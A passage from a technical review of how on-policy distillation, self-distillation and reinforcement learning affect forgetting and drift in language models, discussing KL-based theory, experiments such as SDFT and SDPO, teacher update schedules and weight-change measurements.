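Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. This conflicts with the argument in *RL's Razor*, by which the model should hardly forget because these answers are samples from the nearest successful policy. Forgetting became mild or disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

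Thinking Machines found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own samples made the model worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first updates move the model slightly and the samples no longer come from the current model. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps generating new text and the teacher's correction vanishes once the student matches the teacher.

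Some of the GRPO models ended up far from their starting points in absolute terms. After GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL of 70.6 from its starting point, but its average score on other tasks had not fallen. After SFT, the KL was 1,254.7. Across all runs on the two smallest models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reverse KL with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another the new task. Minimising reverse KL moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL took probability from the first. But when they placed the target further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too. A teacher that has moved a long way could be such a target.

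### The extension to distillation

Thinking Machines extends the argument to distillation, saying that reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both minimise a reverse KL and work by "pruning the space of actions present in the base policy." Tang and Yang cite an experiment that fits this account, in which Ding and Zhang matched the reasoning gains from on-policy distillation without a teacher by suppressing tokens that had low probability under the student.

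Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turned the idea into a training method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's worked example, while the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the anchor shifts as the student learns.

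The teacher is the base model shown an example, and it starts out close to the base model without one. On tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% unaided and 100% when shown the example. Seeing the example shifted its behaviour by 0.68 nats, while SFT on the same examples shifted it by 1.26 nats. The table compares SFT and SDFT on three tasks. The base model averaged 65.5 on six general benchmarks.

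| New task | Base model's score | After SFT | After SDFT | General average after SFT | General average after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot much less. Following SFT with distillation from the original model recovered part of the lost performance. But SDFT differs from SFT in both its training target and the source of its text. A teacher made from the student is also about as conservative as a teacher can be, so these results provide little evidence about a teacher that has been through long reinforcement learning. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on text written by the same teacher, and those students scored lower on the new task, but that comparison doesn't cover forgetting.

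*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares forgetting in on-policy self-distillation and SFT, using the same kind of self-teacher. On-policy self-distillation on programming problems preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers, and it also improved programming more. However, the two runs differed in their loss as well as their training text, so the text alone may not explain the results.

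SDFT also taught the model facts about disasters in 2025, which it could not have known beforehand, so the training did more than prune the model's existing behavior. The model answered 89% of questions about these disasters fully correctly after SDFT, compared with 80% after SFT. It probably learned the new facts because SDFT uses forward KL in practice, and Tang and Yang found that forward KL transfers facts that reverse KL mostly does not.

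In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (May 2026), Nie reported a student that avoided most of the damage done to its teacher. Nie deliberately made a bad teacher by overtraining Qwen3-0.6B-Base with SFT on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A student then learned from this teacher in contexts the student had written. Retention in the table is the share of the base model's score that each model kept, averaged over two general tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

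| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Retention | Drift from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 | – | – |
| Teacher, after heavy SFT | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 | 0.826 | 0.01093 |
| Student of that teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 | 0.952 | 0.01092 |

The student had drifted as far as the teacher but lost only about a quarter as many points on the general tests. If this held for larger models, a student could learn from a teacher while forgetting much less than the teacher did.

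The experiment is very small, with one 0.6-billion-parameter model, one training dataset and one graphics card. Its drift measure compares the words in the models' answers and isn't a KL divergence. Another student in the study drifted furthest, at 0.01470, and kept 98% of its general scores, so the measure may be a poor guide to forgetting.

Nie's method also differs from the usual one. The teacher wrote short continuations of the student's partial answers, and the student learned from them as in SFT. When Nie matched next-token probabilities instead, the student's GSM8K score fell to 0.040. Nie did not train a student on complete answers from the same bad teacher, so the benefit may have come from something other than the student's own contexts, such as gentler training.

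### Slow movement without a pull back

The theorem in *RL's Razor* concerns a choice among policies that earn the same reward. In plain on-policy distillation, the student has no such choice on its training prompts, because the loss is zero only when it matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher always solves the coding problem with recursion. The student could keep using loops under reinforcement learning, but distillation penalises them, and a student that matches the teacher ends up 3.0 nats from its starting point.

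Sampling from the student does slow its movement towards behaviours it rarely shows. Take a choice between two tokens, where the student gives the first a probability p. Under reverse KL, the push on the gap between their logits is proportional to

p · (1 − p) · ( teacher's gap − student's gap ).

On-policy distillation always pushes the student towards the teacher, and the push has no term for the student's starting point. But the starting point affects how long the student takes. If the teacher picks a particular first token 99% of the time, a student that begins by picking it 0.01% of the time needs about 58 times as many small steps to reach 50% as one that begins at 1%, and a student that begins at 0.0001% needs about 4,200 times as many. A training run of ordinary length could therefore transfer a bad habit that the student already shows in 1% of its answers, but not one that it almost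 never shows.

Selecting among existing behaviours can also move a student far from its starting point. On Tang and Yang's branching calculations, students scored under 1% without a skilled teacher and 79% with one. These scores come from always picking the most likely token. If sampled answers scored the same, the two policies would be at least 3.4 nats apart.

A short run offers little protection against the parts of a teacher's shift that the student can pick up quickly. Yang and colleagues stopped after 50 steps, and their students had already caught up with their teachers by then. A defender of the view can still argue that practical runs are short and that small changes are enough, since many abilities need no large change in how a model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to make a model reason at length if it did not already do so, which suggests that large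 changes are slow.

Small updates may be enough to keep the student near its starting point, whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical, scientific or arithmetic problems and distilled them into 1-billion-parameter students. They separately varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, the students' average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the text mattered much less. In arithmetic runs across a wider range of learning rates, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in nearly every matched pair.

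This is the most direct test of whether a student's own samples protect its earlier abilities, and the result suggests that they don't. It may also explain part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, since Chen and colleagues found that SFT usually needed a high learning rate to do well on the new task. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, forward KL reached 71% to 73% accuracy at either learning rate, so students could learn the task without much forgetting.

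Training on the student's own text did have two benefits. It helped students solve harder versions of the arithmetic task, and with reverse KL it reduced how much of the teacher's incidental style they picked up. The second finding supports a narrower version of the view, in which the student learns the skill but picks up fewer of the teacher's irrelevant habits.

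## The view that on-policy distillation has no restraint of its own

When a student trains on its own samples, the samples determine the contexts it learns in, and the objective determines what it learns to write next in each one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Denser ≠ Better* that research on forgetting often confuses these two roles. In their view, training a model on its own samples keeps it near its base only if the objective also keeps it there.

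A model rewarded for success can keep its own way of solving a task, but a distillation loss pulls it towards the teacher's way, as in the earlier example of loops and recursion. A student that fully matches its teacher therefore stays close to its base model only if the teacher is close to it too.

### The excess-drift theorem

Wang and colleagues study self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced. As in SDFT, the teacher is the student's own model with extra context, such as a correct solution. Their theorem extends the idea in *RL's Razor* of the successful policy nearest to the base model to include policies that succeed only some of the time.

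Fix a prompt, and let z be the base model's success rate on it and a the success rate of some trained policy. The policy's distance from the base model then splits in two:

KL(policy || base) = cost of the success rate + cost of the changed mix,

where

cost of the success rate = a · log(a/z) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − z) ),

cost of the changed mix = a · KL(policy's successes || base's successes) + (1 − a) · KL(policy's failures || base's failures).

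A policy's divergence from the base model has two parts. The first depends only on the policy's success rate, so it is the same for all policies that succeed equally often. The second comes from changing the mix of answers among successes or among failures, and it is zero only if the policy keeps the base model's proportions within each group. So the nearest policy with success rate a multiplies the base model's probability of each successful answer by a/z and that of each failed answer by (1 − a)/(1 − z), where z is the base model's success rate.

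A teacher that has just seen a worked solution usually has a different mix. It may favour the method or the format of that solution even when many other answers would succeed too. A student that matches the teacher takes on the same mix, and the theorem gives the resulting excess:

KL(student || base) − KL(nearest policy || base) = KL(student || nearest policy).

The proof uses the log of the ratio between the nearest policy and the base model, which takes only two values, one for successes and one for failures. The student and the nearest policy succeed equally often, so this log ratio has the same average under both. Subtracting that average from KL(student || base) leaves KL(student || nearest policy). This divergence is a sum over the tokens of the student's answers, so small differences in habit add up over a long answer.

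Take again the coding model that can pass the tests with a loop or with recursion. Suppose its teacher has seen a recursive solution:

| Outcome | Base model | Teacher | Nearest policy with the teacher's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with a loop | 15% | 10% | 67.5% |
| Passes with recursion | 5% | 80% | 22.5% |
| Fails | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| KL to the base model, in nats | 0 | 1.97 | 1.15 |

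A student that matches the teacher moves 0.82 nats further than it needed to for a 90% success rate.

To link this excess to forgetting, Wang and colleagues assume that, among policies that succeed equally often on the new task, those with a larger KL(base || policy) forget more. They prove a second version of the theorem for that direction of KL, which gives an excess of 0.22 nats in the example. The link to forgetting depends heavily on the assumption, since drift on the new task's prompts does not necessarily determine how the policy behaves on other prompts.

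The proof also uses nothing specific to distillation. The same equation holds for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which also has an excess unless it reaches the nearest policy. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that distillation drifts further than reinforcement learning. That depends on how far each method's end point is from the nearest policy.

### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

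Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to a teacher with extra context. Extending it to a teacher trained with reinforcement learning is an inference beyond their paper, but the algebra is simple.

Suppose the teacher started from the student's base model and reached the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then multiplies the base model's probability of each successful answer by exp(1/β)/Z and that of each failed answer by 1/Z, where Z = z · exp(1/β) + 1 − z. Its success rate is a = z · exp(1/β)/Z. Substituting this gives

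exp(1/β)/Z = a/z and 1/Z = (1 − a)/(1 − z),

which are exactly the factors of the nearest policy. The teacher is therefore the nearest policy with its success rate, and a student that matches it has no excess at all. In the coding example, a penalty of about β = 0.28 would produce the last column of the table.

So the theorem does not show that on-policy distillation causes excess drift in general. It is still consistent with the view that the method has no restraint of its own, because the restraint in this case comes entirely from the penalty in the teacher's training. Zero excess drift also does not mean a small distance, since the student in the example would still move 1.15 nats from its base.

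The excess reappears if the teacher's training departs from these conditions, for example by using no penalty. In the earlier estimate, ordinary gradient steps reached 99% success with loops in about 97% of the solutions, which implies an excess of about 0.2 nats. That is modest, but it comes from a toy calculation with three outcomes, which can't give the figure for a real network.

Graded rewards matter more for released models. The teachers for Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 all learned partly from graded scores produced by models. Suppose such a model gives a reward of 1 to solutions that use loops and 1.2 to those that use recursion, and β = 0.1. The optimal teacher then uses recursion in 71% of its solutions, compared with 25% for the base model, and its excess is 0.47 nats. It is still the nearest policy with its average reward, but a nearer policy has the same success rate.

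A student whose base model differs from its teacher's can also have an excess, even if the teacher has none relative to its own base. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, such a student moved 0.97 nats to match its teacher. About 0.88 nats of this was the minimum needed to reach the teacher's success rate, and only 0.08 was excess. Base models that differ more in style would presumably produce a larger excess.

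### Four subjects in sequence

Wang and colleagues test their view by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an already post-trained model, on maths, science, tool use and coding in that order. One copy trained with SDPO and a frozen teacher, and another with GRPO without a KL penalty. Each stage lasted 50 steps, except for coding, which lasted 20. These are the scores after the maths stage and at the end:

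| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO, after maths | GRPO, at the end | SDPO, after maths | SDPO, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Science | 50.5 | 51.3 | 61.9 | 47.4 | 70.7 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 9.9 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Logic puzzles (no training) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 72.2 |
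| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.6 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 64.3 | 52.6 |

SDPO learned maths faster than GRPO and finished with the better science score, but it lost nearly all of its gain in maths. GRPO kept its gains and added to them, with its maths score rising another 12.6 points while it trained on other subjects. The maths scores must therefore partly measure something more general than mathematical skill.

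Forgetting alone doesn't explain the collapse in tool use. SDPO's score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 during the tool-use stage itself, and then to 9.9 during coding. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model on tool use alone, SDPO raised its score from 48.9 to 55.5. The earlier stages had apparently left the model in a state where SDPO could no longer teach it the task.

SDPO did worse than GRPO with both models, but it caused a large net loss in only one. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, SDPO's average barely changed, going from 46.0 to 45.6, while GRPO's rose to 59.9. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, SDPO's average fell from 51.6 to 34.9 after maths alone and to 11.6 after tool use, while GRPO's reached 71.8.

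*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reached the opposite conclusion, that SDPO offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO. It tested this on a single coding task, and Wang and colleagues' own results for coding alone support the same conclusion. SDPO with a frozen teacher raised the LiveCodeBench score from 46.7 to 60.1, while GRPO left it at 46.8. General knowledge did not decline in either run. The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about what happens over several stages.

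Even a single stage of training could harm performance on other tasks. Wang and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's text differed from the training text, and found that SDPO did the most damage on benchmarks that were moderately different. Maths training, for example, lowered scores on graduate-level science questions from 62.9 to 58.7 and on logic puzzles from 81.6 to 74.5. The researchers suggest that such tasks are close enough to the training task for the updates to affect them, but too different to benefit.

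The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's and it used 32 questions per step, while GRPO used 8. SDPO also minimised a Jensen–Shannon divergence, whereas most on-policy distillation recipes use reverse KL.

### Learning rate and forgetting

The difference in learning rate could matter a great deal, because learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting in Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments with Llama models. They trained each student for 150 steps and ran every combination of text source, KL direction and learning rate with three random seeds.

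Two of the three teachers, medical and science, are relevant here because they went through 500 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty after SFT. Piskorz and colleagues generally used the final checkpoint. The arithmetic teacher had only SFT.

Students forgot almost nothing at the lower learning rate, 0.00001, but lost 11 to 14 points at the higher one, 0.00005. The seven benchmarks for forgetting covered knowledge, instruction following, programming, social reasoning and safety. Scores for knowledge, instruction following, programming and emotional understanding fell markedly at the higher rate, while those for truthfulness and social bias rose slightly in most runs.

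Piskorz and colleagues also generated training text from mixtures of the two models, and from versions that exaggerated how one model differed from the other. Forgetting changed little across this range. When they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student at the higher learning rate, text skewed toward the student led to more forgetting, although that run used only one seed.

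These results give little support to the claim that the objective determines how much a model forgets, since the direction of KL had no more effect on forgetting than the source of the text did. But forward and reverse KL have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher, and neither includes a term for the base model. The experiment did not test an objective that rewards staying close to the base model.

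The direction of KL clearly affected learning. Forward KL did well in every setting, while average accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL did much better when the student trained on its own text. So there is good reason to pair reverse KL with the student's own samples, even if the pairing does nothing to prevent forgetting.

The evidence suggests that a low learning rate does more than delay the damage, even though it does not pull a student back towards its base. Most of the forgetting occurred in the first 50 steps, after which the scores on the seven benchmarks were fairly stable. In a separate experiment on maths, Qwen2.5 students approximately kept their general scores over 1,000 steps at the lower rate. The learning rates over those steps summed to 0.010, compared with 0.0075 over 150 steps at the higher rate. The damage may therefore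 come more from the size of individual steps than from the amount of training, though the runs also differed in their tasks and batch sizes.

That maths experiment tested whether longer answers change the results. The maths teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, compared with about 94 to 135 for the teachers in the main experiments. Forgetting again depended mainly on the learning rate, and the general average was about 41% at the lower rate and 34% to 36% at the higher. But on-policy distillation with reverse KL now gave the best maths score at the lower rate. Piskorz and colleagues call this advantage only suggestive, because they ran each condition once. Their students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they capped reasoning at 2,000 tokens, far below the lengths at which developers train reasoning models.

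The earlier finding about incidental style suggests that some restraint comes from the method. In that test, Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student kept writing in English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost entirely to Spanish under every other combination of training text and loss. The researchers suggest that once the student has begun an answer in English, the teacher also assigns high probability to continuing in English. But a student that matched the teacher from the first token would begin in Spanish, so this is probably another case of reverse KL failing to teach a behaviour that the student almost never samples.

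The tenfold difference in learning rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment is large enough to explain a lot of forgetting. But SDPO's rate was 0.00001, and Piskorz and colleagues saw almost no forgetting at that rate. Their students were smaller and trained on only one subject, so a rate that was safe for them might not be safe for a larger model trained over four stages. Telling how much of SDPO's forgetting comes from its objective would require a sequential comparison with matched learning rates.

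### Teachers that move with the student

In self-distillation, developers can freeze the teacher or let it follow the student, usually by mixing a small share of the student's weights into the teacher's at every step. A moving teacher stays useful as the student improves, but it also picks up the student's mistakes, so the student can drift from its starting point while staying close to the teacher.

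Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they repeated their sequence with a teacher that mixed in 5% of the student's weights at each step. The average score fell from 55.3 to 0.05 during the tool-use stage. The model endlessly repeated the command that puts a box around a final answer, a format specified in the maths and science prompts but not in the tool-use prompts. As the student wrote the command more often, the updates made the teacher favour it too, and training on that teacher then made the student write it even more. The divergence between the two models dropped sharply during the collapse because their predictions matched on the useless text.

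Changing the order of the subjects or putting coding third prevented a total collapse, but the model still lost most of its ability to use tools. Excluding a random 75% of tokens from the loss kept the average at 23.5, which is still a severe drop.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, identify collapse, which they define broadly as a progressive narrowing of the reasoning a model can produce, as the dominant failure of self-distillation in mathematics. They note that two methods proposed within days of each other treat the teacher in opposite ways. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) freezes the teacher at the initial model, while SDPO lets it change under some form of smoothing.

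Later tests mostly favour freezing the teacher or updating it very slowly. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that updating the teacher at a rate of 5% shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers more sharply and hurt its performance more than freezing the teacher did. The paper's explanation is that a student trained to sound confident becomes an even more confident teacher. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which transfers safe behaviour from widely used languages to others, a frozen teacher gave the best balance. An update rate of 1% reduced general ability somewhat, and 5% badly damaged both safety and general ability.

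Shenfeld and colleagues found the reverse for SDFT. A frozen teacher was stable but consistently did worse, because it did not reflect what the student had learned, and a moving average did best. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. In Wang and colleagues' maths runs, the AIME score was between 56 and 58 with teacher update rates of 0%, 0.5% and 1%, but fell to 52.7 at 2% and 34.4 at 5%. This suggests that the findings are compatible, since updating the teacher slowly may help or do no harm, depending on the task, while updating it quickly is risky.

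The timing of the updates matters as well as their size. Wang and colleagues compared the 5% rate with a teacher that stayed frozen for ten steps and then took on 40% of the student's weights at once, which adds up to about the same movement. This raised the AIME score from 34.4 to 55.0. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested more schedules by training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions for 100 steps:

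| How the teacher follows the student | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full copy at every step | Stopped after early collapse |
| Full copy every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Full copy every 20 steps | 0.629 |
| Full copy every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| 4% of the student's weights at every step | 0.713 |
| Never | 0.697 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that long periods with a frozen teacher keep training stable. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Every interval they tried from 3 to 20 steps did worse than never updating the teacher, and the 50-step schedule updates it only once before the run's final step. In a 300-step run, training with the 50-step schedule collapsed at step 189 and ended with a score of zero, which they attribute to copying the student while it was drifting. Their best result, 0.806, came from updating the teacher only after a minimum wait, and only if the student's reward had improved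 and its longest answers had not grown too long relative to the average. That rule replaced the teacher three times in 300 steps.

When the teacher is a separate model that has finished its reinforcement learning, it stays fixed throughout distillation, so this feedback loop cannot arise within a run. It could arise over several rounds if developers turn each merged student into the next set of teachers, as Xiaomi proposes for MiMo-V2-Flash. Reinforcement learning between rounds would correct habits that lower the reward, but a habit that the reward does not penalise could pass from student to teacher and back.

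## How far students move compared with their teachers

Each view implies how far the student should move from the base model. If the student inherits the teacher's shift, it should move about as far as the teacher did. If training on its own samples restrains it, it should move less. If the method itself doesn't restrain it, the student may move just as far, or move further in directions the teacher never took. Researchers have compared the student and teacher on prompts like those in training, on other prompts, and in their weights, and the answer depends on the comparison.

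Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proved the excess-drift theorem, made the fullest comparison on other prompts. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, they studied how well a student keeps and uses what its teachers learned through reinforcement learning when the prompts differ from those in training.

### Problems longer than the training problems

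Their first experiment uses a model of 100 million parameters, which they pretrained from scratch on generated maths problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations turned one copy of it into a teacher. A second copy then learned from this teacher on the same problems. For each length of problem, the researchers calculated the share of the teacher's gain that the student took over:

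(student's score − base model's score) / (teacher's score − base model's score).

The share was 93% to 96% on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17, which none of the models had trained on. Some of what the teacher had learned carried over to these longer problems, and the student picked up most of it.

A student that makes slightly more mistakes per operation than its teacher will fall further behind as problems get longer, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose compounding mistakes alone left the student solving 80% as many 16-operation problems as the teacher. It would then solve about 85% as many 12-operation problems, and the real students did better than that. (This assumes that the base model solves almost none of the longest problems.)

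### Teachers trained from Qwen3-8B

The main experiments start from Qwen3-8B, which is already post-trained. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train three maths teachers from it, one on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and one each on the harder MATH and DAPO datasets. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, using the dataset that teacher was trained on. Training used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) for the teachers and none for the students.

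On GSM8K and MATH500, which the researchers count as in-distribution, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. On three competition benchmarks (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), teachers and students both fell below the base model, which averages about 79 points there:

| Training, starting from Qwen3-8B | Average change on the competition benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one dataset (the teachers) | −11.43 |
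| Distillation from one of these teachers | −8.56 |
| Reinforcement learning on several datasets together | −15.73 |
| Distillation from several of these teachers | −11.18 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B on one dataset | −2.96 |

Students of a single specialist lost three quarters as many points as their teachers. In the smaller experiment, students picked up a similar share of their teachers' gain. Both results are consistent with students adopting most of the change in their teachers' behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, whether it helps or hurts. They don't prove this, because two models can lose the same number of points on different problems.

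The contrast between 97% and three quarters is also smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of the teacher's score, not its gain. Qwen3-8B scores 83.4 on GSM8K before this training. If a teacher scored 96 and its student scored 97% of that, the student would have made only 77% of the teacher's gain. So the evidence that students copy their teachers less faithfully on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones comes from the smaller experiment, not the Qwen3 results.

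The way the researchers sorted the benchmarks may also exaggerate the difference between students and teachers. They counted a benchmark as in-distribution only if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it, so the competition benchmarks are, by construction, ones on which at least one teacher did badly. Some of that may have been bad luck, which the students' separate training runs would not share. The students would then show smaller losses than their teachers even if distillation did nothing to limit them. Thresholds from 95% to 98% sort the benchmarks the same way, so the teachers' losses were not marginal. But the researchers didn't repeat the training runs with other random seeds, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the difference.

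The losses may also come from the limit on answer length in training, which was 8,192 tokens (16,384 for DAPO), while the competition tests allowed 32,768. A model trained under a tight limit may learn to stop reasoning early, which lowers scores much more on AIME than on school problems. However, the students of the maths teachers also did worse outside long competition problems, scoring below the base model on most coding benchmarks.

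### A teacher that beats the base model

A student could forget because its teacher had forgotten. To test this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the specialist teachers with Qwen3-32B, which generally scores higher than Qwen3-8B, including on the competition problems. The students came within 0.62 points of this teacher on the in-distribution tests, but still ended up 2.96 points below their own starting point on the competition benchmarks.

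Students can't have inherited that loss from a teacher that was better than they were, so it is the study's best evidence that students also drift on their own. Students of the specialists lost 8.56 points, but the 5.6 points left after subtracting 2.96 may not equal the loss they inherited. A student's own drift presumably depends on how much the training changes it, and the two kinds of teacher may have changed their students by different amounts.

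Qwen3-8B's training history helps explain the result. Alibaba had already distilled the model from Qwen3-32B or the larger flagship on a broad range of prompts. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled it again from one of those models on a narrow range of prompts, it lost some of what it had gained from the broader training.

The loss disappeared when the researchers replaced 10% of the GSM8K problems with problems from OpenR1, a more varied maths collection. The student of Qwen3-32B then beat the base model on all five benchmarks. It solved as many AIME problems as its teacher in at least one of eight attempts, and on AMC it scored 100 against the teacher's 95. However, OpenR1 includes competition mathematics, so the training data now contained prompts similar to the test problems. The result shows that a student can learn from a good teacher on such prompts when it practises on some of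 them, but it is much weaker evidence about prompts that remain outside the mixture.

The researchers tried this mixture only with the larger teacher. With a specialist that has itself become worse at competition problems, practising on such problems could make the student match the teacher's losses more closely. (They also tried replaying prompts with the base model as teacher, and editing the weights after training, both of which recovered some of the lost performance.)

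### Tasks that need two skills at once

A developer who merges specialists usually hopes that the student will be able to combine their skills. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned coding from one larger model and reading long documents from another. Its scores were:

| Test | Base model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | 92.68 | 96.34 | 97.56 |
| Long documents (LongBench-v2, mostly hard questions) | 40.50 | 53.72 | 61.98 |
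| Questions about long code (LongBench-v2 Code) | 44.00 | 44.00 | 50.00 and 58.00 |

The student closed 75% of the gap to its teacher in coding and 62% in long documents, but none of the gap on questions that needed both skills. Students that learned only one skill scored 42 and 40 on the combined task, slightly below the base model. All the scores on that task are multiples of 2, so each question is probably worth 2 points, and the differences among the students may be noise. The lack of any gain is less likely to be noise, because both teachers did clearly better.

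Other combinations turned out less badly. When the student learned coding and tool use from a shared teacher, its score for repairing real software rose from 6.63 to 8.05, 44% of the way to the teacher's 9.84. When it learned maths and long documents, its score rose from 55.38 to 60.63 on one combined test and fell from 50.88 to 49.75 on another.

Reinforcement learning on both skills together left a similar gap, so the problem isn't specific to distillation. In a small synthetic task, reinforcement learning did better than distillation. A three-layer network learned two new arithmetic operations separately and then had to apply one after the other. Averaged over five seeds, joint reinforcement learning after a short SFT stage reached 93% and 90% on the two orders, while distillation from two specialists reached 78% and 74%. The specialists scored only 1% to 2%, so the distilled student far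 outperformed both of its teachers. That result is hard to describe as either inheriting their shifts or damping them.

### Changes in the weights

Comparing weights before and after training measures how far a model moved without depending on the choice of prompts. The usual measure is the norm of the update, the square root of the sum of every weight's squared change. In the maths experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the norm was 0.154 for the students, 55% of the teachers' 0.278. The students' changes were also concentrated in fewer directions. In each weight matrix, the 64 strongest directions of change accounted for 69% of the update's squared norm, compared with 40% for the teachers.

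*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ordering in two other pairs. Both pairs started from R1-Distill-1.5B. The teachers, DeepScaleR-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, are public models that other developers had trained from that checkpoint by reinforcement learning. The paper gives the norm of each update as a percentage of the norm of the original weights. It also counts the weights that changed by no more than 0.00001 after rounding to BF16, a number format that keeps two or three significant digits.

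| Model made from R1-Distill-1.5B | Size of the update | Weights practically unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (teacher) | 0.073% | 78% |
| Its on-policy student | 0.049% | 83% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.828% | 27% |
| JustRL (teacher) | 0.497% | 35% |
| Its on-policy student | 0.117% | 70% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.719% | 29% |

JustRL had moved almost seven times as far as DeepScaleR, but its student moved only 2.4 times as far as DeepScaleR's student. A teacher that has moved further thus moves its student further, but much less than proportionally. However, the students made only one pass through about 17,000 problems, so JustRL's student may simply have had more left to learn when training stopped.

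Students also tend to change the same weights as their teachers. Of the weights that changed in DeepScaleR's student, 68% had also changed in DeepScaleR, compared with 22% by chance. But the two students also changed many of the same weights as each other. Of the weights that changed in DeepScaleR's student, 79% also changed in JustRL's student, compared with 30% by chance. Much of the overlap between student and teacher therefore probably comes from the starting checkpoint, which makes some weights easier to change than others, whatever the teacher.

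### Why a smaller update need not mean a restrained student

Wang, Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the smaller updates. At the first step, before the student has moved, one can write the direction in which distillation pushes the weights as

distillation gradient = η · reinforcement learning gradient + remainder.

Here η measures how closely the teacher's shift follows the reward, and the remainder contains whatever else changed in the teacher, such as its style. If the teacher is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the remainder is zero. If the teacher is also close to the base model, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then η is about √(2 · KL(base || teacher)). The researchers put this KL at 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token, so η is between 0.20 and 0.77. They observed distillation gradients about 60% as large as those of reinforcement learning.

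They then argue that forgetting grows with the square of the update when the update is small, so the student should forget at most about η² times as much as the teacher. Their measurements don't fit this well. With an update 55% as large, the student should have lost about 31% as many points as its teacher, or 3.5 points, but it lost 8.56. Relative to how far their weights moved, the students forgot more than the teachers did.

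The theory also describes only the first step. A smaller gradient slows the student down, but it doesn't determine where the student ends up if training continues until the student matches the teacher.

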